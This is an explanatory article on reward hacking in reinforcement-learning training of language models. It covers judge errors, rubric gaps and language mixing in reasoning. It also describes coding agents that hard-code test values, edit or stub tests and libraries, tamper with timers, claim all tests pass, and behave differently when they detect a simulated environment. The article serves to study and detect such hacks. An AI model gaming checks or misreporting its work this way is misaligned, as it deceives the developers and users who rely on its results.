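Training a judge on examples doesn't make it safe in general. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several ways of checking mathematical answers during training. At each checkpoint, it sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o mark the policy's responses as well. With a fine-tuned judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the training reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's marks after about 450 iterations, but with a rule-based verifier it did not. Comparing the two scores is a useful way to detect reward hacking, but GPT-4o itself accepted "Let's solve this problem step by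 step." as an answer to more than half of the GSM8K questions. A policy that exploited a flaw common to both judges might therefore go undetected.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

So far the exploits have had two causes. Sometimes the judge gives credit for something the answer doesn't contain, and sometimes it applies its instructions correctly but the instructions leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, tries to measure these separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the judge's marks and the panel's must come from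 the judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training run | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Medical, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
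| Medical, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise could happen even if the policy wasn't getting better at fooling the weak judge. If the judge makes a steady number of random mistakes, they will form a growing share of new credits as real improvement slows. But the policy did get slightly worse late in training. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.28. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.32.

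The researchers had language models classify all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36%, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, for instance two items where the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer that merely matched the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, object that this work documents the judges' failures but overlooks their causes.

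To find gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the original model, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

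They suggest the cause is a flaw that the rubrics share with recall. Criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

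The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers phrased the second comparison. They instructed the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it required the panel to penalise exactly what the policy had learned to do.

The four runs give a rough estimate of how much harm came from the weak judge and how much from the rubric. The medical policy's overall score without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Using the strong judge therefore reduced the decline by 58% in medicine and 81% in science. The rubric doesn't account for all of the remaining decline, because the strong judge also makes mistakes. The percentages could also easily shift, since there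 was only one training run per setting. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about rubrics, reporting in *Chasing the Tail* that rubric-based rewards substantially reduce over-optimisation. They stress that the rubrics should distinguish among great and diverse answers.

A panel of three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compute

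gap = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric),

averaged over tokens and answers. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs it closely followed the panel's marks (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Under the weak judge, the training reward was still near its highest at the end, long after the panel's marks had peaked.

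The gap can't reveal a bad rubric, though. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. Anyone reading high-scoring answers should therefore judge each one before looking at its rubric.

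## Why did models trained on correct answers mix languages?

Models trained against a verifier that checks only the final answer also pick up odd habits, even though compliments and bullet points don't raise their reward. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer, sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek describes the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a model that had only learned to predict text and went straight to GRPO, with 16 answers per question and this reward:

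reward = accuracy + format.

The accuracy term came from a verifier, and the format term required the policy to put its reasoning between two tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had seen policies hack them. Nothing in the reward depended on the language of the reasoning, and the KL penalty did little to keep that language from changing. The penalty's weight β was only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy, so the policy could drift slowly over the 10,400 steps with almost no penalty.

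During training, accuracy on AIME, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy can't reveal a change of language, because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Anyone who reads a transcript can see the change at once, but they have to look at the reasoning, because final answers mostly stay in the user's language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, a similar model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model works through an English word problem about imaginary coins, states the result in a single line of Chinese, and returns to English for its conclusion.

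### A reward for staying in one language

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a third term to the reward:

language consistency = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

If 50 words out of 1,000 are in the wrong language, this term is 0.95 instead of 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, so those 50 words increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

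The pressure against foreign words varies between prompts, because DeepSeek's version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half of the 16 answers are right, correctness matters far more than a few foreign words. If all 16 are right and only one contains a foreign word, training discourages that answer as strongly as it would one wrong answer among 15 right ones. The term should therefore work best on problems the policy already solves reliably.

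DeepSeek also cleaned the training data. It first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To make these, another model translated R1-Zero's reasoning into the language of the question. When DeepSeek later collected about 600,000 more examples, it left out mixed-language reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly lowered performance. The experiment used a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, a small model trained to imitate R1's outputs, though other papers cite the result as if it were about R1 itself. Without the language reward, the model's language consistency deteriorated steadily during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency held, maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. A slight drop on one of two benchmarks, in one small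 model, is weak evidence that mixing languages helps.

### Is it a reward hack?

If the verifier is sound, switching languages can raise the score only by making correct answers more likely. DeepSeek wanted correct answers, so mixing languages isn't a hack by the usual definition. DeepSeek also wanted readable reasoning, but it had left that out of the reward.

The cause matters because it determines what a developer gives up by stopping a model from mixing languages. The model may have drifted between languages because nothing penalised mixing. Switching may make the model more accurate, in which case training reinforced it. Or the model may have learned from its training data to reason in certain languages and return to them. More than one of these explanations could be true.

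Li and colleagues looked for the training stage at which language mixing appears. They gave models the 500 problems in the maths benchmark MATH500, in both Chinese and English, and counted the answers with at least one language switch.

| Model | Main training after text prediction | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | example answers, human preferences | 8.8% | 0.0% |
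| QwQ-32B-Preview | adds verifiers | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B (later release) | adds verifiers | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | example answers, human preferences | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | verifiers only | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | verifiers, language reward, other stages | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The Qwen models fit the idea of drift. Training on human examples and preferences suppressed mixing, and training against verifiers let it return. Longer answers don't explain the increase, since QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about once every 220 tokens, compared with about once every 2,000 for the Instruct model.

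Drift alone doesn't explain the results for the DeepSeek models. R1-Zero mixed languages barely more than V3 did, and less than R1, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 not to mix them. Li and colleagues suggest that their results may conflict with DeepSeek's account because they always sampled the most probable token. Drift alone also doesn't explain why the models switched languages so often on Chinese prompts and almost never on English ones.

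In saved checkpoints of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the share of mixed-language answers to English problems rose from 25% to 100% over 1,800 steps. This is surprising given the last column of the table. Up to step 800, mixed answers scored higher than unmixed ones (0.68 against 0.44 at that step), so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200 the unmixed answers scored slightly higher, yet the share of mixed answers still reached 100%.

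This evidence is thin. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may rest on as few as 64 answers, in which case only nine at step 1,200 were unmixed. The score differences also match a single average over all the answers, so they could reflect which problems led to mixing.

### Does switching make the answers better?

Li and colleagues tested the effect of language mixing by blocking all tokens of one language while QwQ-32B-Preview was writing, so that it had to reason in the other. Restricting it to Chinese on the Chinese version of MATH500 cut its accuracy from about 91% to 85%, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500 (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese.

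Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself lower performance. A model that is about to write "undefined" in a Chinese sentence has to continue with something it would not otherwise have produced.

In a finer test, Li and colleagues compared answers with and without a language switch at a single point. They collected 2,670 such comparisons for the exam questions, forcing the switch in some of them. The switch made no difference to whether the final answer was right in 76% of the comparisons, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14%, and did the reverse in 10%. Much of the 14% and the 10% is probably chance, because almost any change of wording can flip the answer to a hard problem.

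They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which language switches would help, and let it block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions, averaged over five random splits of the data. But each split had only about 24 exam questions in its test set, so a 2.9-point gain is less than one extra correct answer per split.

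Reading the reasoning suggests that the switches have several causes. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview often borrowed a single English word that was shorter or less ambiguous, which might save a little effort. "Undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait" and "Final Answer", which it may have picked up from examples in training. Sometimes it changed language entirely when it was stuck, and it usually still failed to solve the problem.

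### The pull of English and Chinese

DeepSeek attributes the mixing to its base model having learned mostly from English and Chinese text. Results from other languages support this. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) translated logic puzzles into five languages and restricted the reasoning of three distilled R1 models to particular scripts. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models did about as well in the native script as with no restriction. On Hindi puzzles, they did worst in Hindi script, and restricting them to the Latin alphabet improved accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms.

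Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one, so the benefit came from reasoning in a language the model knew well rather than from alternating between two.

Distilled models also mix languages, even though they learned by imitating examples, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Wang and colleagues measured mixing by the entropy of the languages across the lines of a chain of thought, which is zero if every line is in the same language. Imitating R1 raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.07 to 0.23. The increase was largest on Arabic puzzles (0.08 to 0.51) and French ones (0.12 to 0.43), and tiny on English ones. DeepSeek had tried to filter mixed-language reasoning out of the examples, so the model probably learned to reason in English and Chinese, then carried this over to questions in other languages.

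Wang and colleagues also decoded the intermediate layers into words. For Hindi prompts, Latin script dominated until the last few layers. Each script's share inside the models rose and fell with its share in the written reasoning, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.996. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty would correlate.

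The training data best explain which language a model switches to, and reinforcement learning allowed the switching because the reward didn't penalize it. The evidence that switching improves accuracy comes mainly from one model on one benchmark. Language mixing in these models was probably more a side effect than a strategy. Removing it should reduce accuracy only slightly in English or Chinese, but forcing a model to reason in Hindi could reduce accuracy a lot.

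Later models still mixed languages. In the same study, the entropy for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.04 on elementary mathematics to 0.35 on college mathematics, averaged over 15 languages, and for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 0.51 to 0.84. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may not apply to current models.

### Odd words and gibberish

Reasoning can also become hard to read without changing language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) quotes some reasoning that drops its grammar, such as "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." It also quotes a much stranger excerpt from OpenAI's o3, taken from a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, that includes "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A little of this vocabulary makes sense to someone who has read enough of it. For example, "watchers"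 in other excerpts seems to mean human overseers.

This doesn't show up in an accuracy curve either. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes training distilled R1 models on maths under different settings. Several settings, especially those that sampled words more randomly, produced high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens in the reasoning.

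Jose had GPT-4o grade the legibility of reasoning from 14 models on graduate-level science questions. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages, then returned to normal prose for the answer. He considered whether the gibberish was a meaningless product of unstable training, a leftover that still helped trigger the next step, or a private code.

To test whether the gibberish was useful, Jose cut QwQ's reasoning off where it became illegible and asked for an answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36%, but a commenter pointed out that the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each question, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.06), which is evidence against the idea that the gibberish is a code that works better than plain language.

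Some of the gibberish evidently arose because the commercial host Jose used was running R1 badly. An online note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with his code on a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29% of answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. Both hosts seem to have run the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so the note doesn't establish what the first host did wrong.

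Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the QwQ results were less likely to depend on the host, though he wasn't sure. Another commenter had trouble reproducing the R1 scores and found that graders disagreed, possibly because some marked down coherent Chinese.

Reading the output revealed the problem immediately, because "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" is obviously not chemistry. But reading could not show whether reinforcement learning or a misconfigured server had produced the text. Jose concluded that he should have compared the model's accuracy on several hosts first. The same caution applies to the DeepSeek rows in the table of language switches, because Li and colleagues also ran those models through OpenRouter, the service that had connected Jose to the faulty host.

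## How did coding models pass tests without solving the task?

A mathematics verifier compares the policy's final answer with the known one, which leaves little to exploit. In coding tasks, the verifier has to run the program the policy wrote. This gives the policy more ways to influence its own score, especially when it works as an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands over many steps.

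### How tests become a reward

A unit test calls a piece of code with a particular input and checks the output. During training the policy writes or edits some code, the verifier runs the tests, and the reward is usually 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Suppose the task is to convert whole numbers from 1 to 3,999 into Roman numerals, and the tests try 4, 9 and 2024. This function passes:

```python
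def to_roman(n):
    if n == 4:
        return "IV"
    if n == 9:
        return "IX"
    if n == 2024:
        return "MMXXIV"
    return ""
```

It gives the wrong answer for the other 3,996 numbers. This is special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected outputs for the known tests instead of solving the general problem. (Anthropic sometimes calls the crudest form, as here, hard-coding.)

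A policy that can write a real converter gets no extra reward from this trick, since both versions score 1. The trick raises reward on tasks where the policy's genuine attempts usually fail, and it raises reward most when a test is wrong. If a test expects an incorrect value, correct code scores 0 and only a hack can score 1, so every reward on that task reinforces hacking.

The function above earns the same reward as a proper converter, so ranking by reward can't separate them, and reviewers have to sample among the passes. If one pass in 20 is a hack, a random sample of 60 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers are more likely to find hacks by reading passes on hard tasks where no other attempt passed, or passes in which the policy changed a test file.

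### Special-casing in Claude

Anthropic, the developer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave an early account of this behavior in the model's system card, a report on its testing and risks released in February 2025. In agentic coding sessions, the model occasionally wrote code that returned the expected test values directly, or edited a failing test to match its code's output. It typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging. After repeated failures, particularly when the tests had conflicting requirements, it wrote special cases for the tests, often labelled with a comment such as "# special case for test XYZ".

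Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed it because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after a series of failures. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic partly corrected it before launch, but the card gives no rates. Anthropic advises customers to watch for three signs: many rounds of editing and testing on one file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files. These signs would also help someone choose which training transcripts to read.

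The next card, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes coding tasks that Anthropic designed so that no honest solution could pass, then gave to old and new models. One task asked for a function that computes integrals, and the last of its four tests expected 0.152621 where the right value is about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct integrator, failed the last test, and added lines that returned the expected value for each of the four tests. In its closing message, it said that all tests passed and listed the special cases among the function's features. When instructed not to hard-code any test cases, it still special-cased the last one.

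Opus 4 also special-cased the last test when the prompt gave no such instruction. It multiplied the correct result by 0.152621/0.8427 for that one input, then said in its final message that the test appeared to be wrong. With the instruction, it left the code correct and reported the faulty test.

Opus 4 also wrote tests so permissive that nearly any code would pass, and it wrapped one output in an object made to satisfy a particular test. In another case, its code inspected the call stack (the record of which functions are running) and behaved differently if a certain test had called it. Some of these exploits are easy to spot because the model comments on them. After inserting the number 10 to satisfy a test it couldn't explain, Opus 4 wrote "This is clearly a hack", made a couple more attempts, and submitted the hack anyway.

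### Fixes and rates

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic repeatedly improved its classifiers and also searched transcripts without specifying in advance what to look for. It trained human reviewers to recognise hacks in its coding environments. It made the environments harder to exploit, changed their instructions to match the behaviour that was rewarded, and adjusted the reward itself. It also ran new evaluations throughout training as an early warning.

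Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, gives the resulting hack rates for four models:

| Evaluation | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hack-prone tasks, judged by classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Hack-prone tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Impossible tasks, with instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 7% | 19% | 18% |
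| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The drop in the first row probably overstates the improvement. Anthropic chose those tasks by hand because Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack them, so almost any other model would look better on them. The size of the improvement also depends on how hacks are detected. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the hack rate fell by 91% when measured by the classifier but by only 48% when measured by the hidden tests, which the model couldn't see.

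Hidden tests and the classifier produce different errors. Sonnet 3.7's integral function was correct apart from its special cases, so it could pass hidden tests with other inputs, and only someone reading the code would find the hack. A genuine attempt with a bug can fail hidden tests and may be counted as a hack in the hidden-test rate. The classifier may also miss some hacks. Reading the solutions on which the two methods disagree would be a useful check.

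The instruction not to hard-code made a large difference for the newer models and none for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic first published rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4 in that row, then found an error and corrected them to 19% and 7%. The correction reversed the order of the two models, but the commentary in the Claude 4 card still describes Opus 4 as possibly easier to steer.

The most surprising result in the table is from the first training environment, because user testing had missed the behaviour. Sonnet 3.7 hacked more than half the time there, so ten transcripts would probably have contained about five hacks. The rate in the second environment was 4%, so a reader who sampled only from that one could easily have concluded that the model was fine.

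Later models still hacked when given impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, or 20% when instructed not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) were 45% and 37.5%. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each may rest on as few as 40 attempts. If so, the models differed by only three attempts without the instruction. The tasks may also have changed since 2025, which makes comparisons with the table above unreliable.

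The summary also covers impossible tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of these, or 3.8% when instructed not to hack. Opus 4.6 hacked 24.0% without the instruction and 31.6% with it, so telling a model not to hack doesn't reliably help.

Anthropic's method for finding hacks has changed less than its models have. Liu and Hu (2026) review 13 Anthropic cards in *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* and conclude that the company's core method is to have its best current model monitor the training of the next one.

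### Other companies' models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on a varied set of coding and non-coding tasks. All of them exploited flaws in the tasks, xAI's Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate of exploitation. Anthropic has published more on this problem than most developers, but these results suggest its models are less prone to it than other leading models.

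*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an online post from 2025, collects cases from several companies. In one case, an OpenAI reasoning model in training had to repair a code base so that its tests passed. When it hit an error involving Pandas, a widely used data library, it replaced the library with a stub, an empty stand-in. It then deleted and stubbed 19 other files until every test passed.

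METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. The scoring program first ran a slow reference solution, then timed o3's code and checked that the outputs matched. o3's code copied the reference solution's output, and a later version tampered with the timer. METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of its runs across two sets of tasks. That is far below the Claude figures above, but METR's tasks weren't designed to be impossible or prone to hacking.

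The post also describes a case that the developers missed. Sakana AI built an agent to speed up graphics-chip code and published optimised programs that its checker had marked as correct. Independent researchers then found that one program did no calculation and instead reused a part of memory where the reference program had left the answer.

The post suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more persistent and more willing to try unlikely solutions, and that newer models can carry out hacks that older ones couldn't. Persistence would explain why Sonnet 3.7 wrote special cases after several honest attempts had failed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise reports that models may cheat more severely when stuck or blocked from easier paths.

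### Broken tool calls and postponed edits

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has documented some less obvious exploits by its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, trains the model on them and releases it again, as often as every five hours.

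Cursor's Composer learned to write invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands, and each call has to be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so training never penalised one. Suppose a valid attempt earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a valid attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example counts as zero. An invalid call is therefore the better option whenever the chance of success is below one half.

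Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without any planning by the model. Penalizing failed attempts makes valid calls on similar tasks less likely and other outputs more likely, and broken calls were the only output that training never discouraged. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

Reading high-reward samples could not have revealed this exploit, because Cursor had removed the relevant examples from the training data. Anyone who reads rollouts should therefore also read a sample of the ones the pipeline discards and check whether they come mostly from hard tasks.

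In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and any one of these questions might look sensible to a reader. But the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the decline, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

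Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training on real use, but also harder to get away with, because users who want their work done will complain. This argument is plausible for hacks that users can see and that the reward accounts for. It doesn't fit the broken tool calls, because the data pipeline dropped the evidence, and it only partly fits the clarifying questions, because the reward did not reflect users' annoyance at having no code.

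### Hacks that leave good code behind

Composer's developers also watch for habits that don't affect the tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that the model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and at another point stopped using any tool except the terminal. The developers added rewards to correct such behaviour when necessary. The report doesn't explain the comments, but the length penalty may be the reason. It is based on a weighted sum that counts thinking and tool use separately, so if text inside a tool call is penalised less than thinking, moving the reasoning into comments would raise the reward.

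Small terms like this matter most when all the answers to a prompt pass the tests, and one like DeepSeek's language reward could then dominate. To prevent this, Cursor doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For the next model, Cursor created 25 times as many synthetic tasks. One method, which it calls feature deletion, starts with a working code base and a large set of tests. An agent deletes the code for one feature while keeping the rest working, and the policy has to rebuild the feature, with the tests as the reward. In Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company reports two workarounds that it hadn't expected:

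- The model found a cache left behind by a Python type checker, a tool that checks whether code uses data consistently. It worked out the cache's format and recovered the signature (the name and inputs) of a deleted function.
- It found Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, and decompiled it to reconstruct another company's programming interface.

Recovering the original code defeats the purpose of the task because it lets the policy skip some of the work of building the feature, which Cursor wanted it to practise. A programmer who had accidentally deleted a file might do the same and deserve credit for it. The resulting code may be good enough to pass hidden tests, and someone who read only the finished code would see nothing wrong. The evidence is in the tool calls, which Cursor examined with what it calls "agentic monitoring tools". Cursor doesn't describe how those tools work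 or how often the model used either workaround.

Customers may never encounter tricks like these. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when it is running in a simulated environment and then behaves differently than it does in production. This would limit what user testing can reveal about the model's behavior in training.

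### A loophole learned within 100 steps

The developers' accounts don't isolate causes, because each company changed many things at once. Two experiments with smaller open models give clearer evidence, although their results at first seem to contradict each other.

In the first, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, using GRPO with 16 answers per problem. A function called run_tests() contained the tests. The researchers left a loophole that let an answer replace this function by defining its own with the same name. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention that an answer could replace it. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

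Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four steps at 256 answers per step. These rare hacks could still spread because the only passing answer in a group earns a large advantage. The model learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps. At step 200, the end of training, it hacked in about 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests, so about 93% of answers contained the replacement. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked.

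The model lost no reward on those 14%, and they show how a habit can spread to problems where it isn't needed. In some runs, correct solutions later became rarer because code that replaces the tests gets the same score whether or not the rest of it works.

The model may have misunderstood what run_tests() was for. When the researchers tried a more detailed prompt to rule out this confusion, the hack rate fell to about 21%. They ran this version only once, but the drop suggests that the original rate was higher partly because the prompt explained so little.

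They also compared two remedies, using a detector that identified every hack correctly. Penalising hacked answers kept hacking near zero. Discarding them from training let it rise to 0.9%, because correct answers that also replaced the tests still received the full reward and became more common. Cursor had the same problem with broken tool calls, because discarding an example doesn't discourage the behaviour in it. When the detector was unreliable, though, penalties reduced what the model learned about coding slightly more than discarding did at the same detector accuracy.

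### Why another group saw almost no hacking

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, expected a similar result but didn't get one. For *Investigating reward hacking*, it built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed verifier, and one secure verifier checks what the code does. Some exploits require only a particular string in a comment, while others are difficult for the best open coding models. Every problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message.

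EleutherAI tried many training set-ups, mainly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. It measured hacking by the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers. In its published example run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap also overstates the hacking, because some of the flawed verifiers passed honest code with bugs. The models learned to hack at a useful rate only when the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits, and the group considered such prompts too unlike ordinary training.

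| | LeetCode environment | EleutherAI's environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Qwen3-4B | mainly Qwen 3 8B and 14B |
| Exploits | one, the same in every problem | 26 kinds over about 750 problems |
| Clue in the prompt | name of the test function | disguised hint |
| Hacking after training | about 79% of answers | very slow growth, if any |

The number of exploits is probably the most important difference. In the LeetCode environment, an exploit that works on one problem works on all the others, so every success makes the next more likely. If EleutherAI's exploits were spread evenly, each would work on only about 29 problems, and a model that had learned one would still have to produce each of the other 25 in a rollout before training could reinforce it.

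A model could overcome this by learning a general tendency to look for flaws. EleutherAI tested for that by fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then giving them problems with the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. When it didn't, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%.

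This explanation reconciles the two results fairly well. Qwen3-4B did not need to generalise from one exploit to another, because a single exploit was enough. The explanation remains untested, since the experiments also differed in model size, problem difficulty and training settings. Training Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems again, with a different loophole in each small group of problems, would test it directly.

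Once a single loophole has spread through an environment, as it did on LeetCode, almost any handful of passing solutions will include an example of it. A large collection of synthetic tasks, such as Cursor's, is more likely to have many flaws that each affect a few tasks, and a random sample of passing solutions may include at most one example of each. In that case, reviewers would do better to sample each type of task separately.

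## Can word counts against the reference model surface these habits automatically?

Sampling each type of task separately means more answers to read, but a program can count the words in every answer. Many of the habits described so far consist of particular words. "Negatively effecting", "I must disclose" and a code comment that begins "special case for test" should all stand out when we compare the policy's word counts with the reference model's.

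A policy also seems to learn word preferences easily. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, trained policies on two datasets and planted one bias in the judge per run. Preferences for certain words and for self-praise each led to reward hacking on both datasets. A preference for a certain tone did not lead to it on one dataset, nor did a preference for certain formatting on the other. On a strict instruction-following test, the policy trained with the word preference scored 27.3, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a planted bias.

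### Ranking the words

The method has five steps:

1. Have the policy and the reference model answer the same varied prompts, with the same sampling settings.
2. Count every word and every two- or three-word phrase in each set of answers.
3. Rank them by the z-score defined below.
4. Read the entries at the top of the list in context, and drop those with an innocent explanation.
5. For each remaining entry, compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt with and without it.

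For a given word, let y_P and y_R be its counts in the policy's and the reference model's answers, and n_P and n_R the total numbers of words. A small constant α, added to every count, avoids dividing by zero, and α₀ is α times the size of the vocabulary. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y_P + α) / (n_P + α₀ − y_P − α)] − ln[(y_R + α) / (n_R + α₀ − y_R − α)],

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives

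z = δ / √(1/(y_P + α) + 1/(y_R + α)).

Suppose each model has written a million words, and "goblin" appears 110 times in the policy's answers and 40 times in the reference model's. That is a rise of 175%. Smoothing hardly matters at these counts, so δ is about ln(110/40), or 1.01. The standard error is √(1/110 + 1/40), or about 0.185, and z is about 5.5. With a tenth as much text and counts of 11 and 4, the rise would still be 175%, but z would be only 1.7, which could easily arise by chance.

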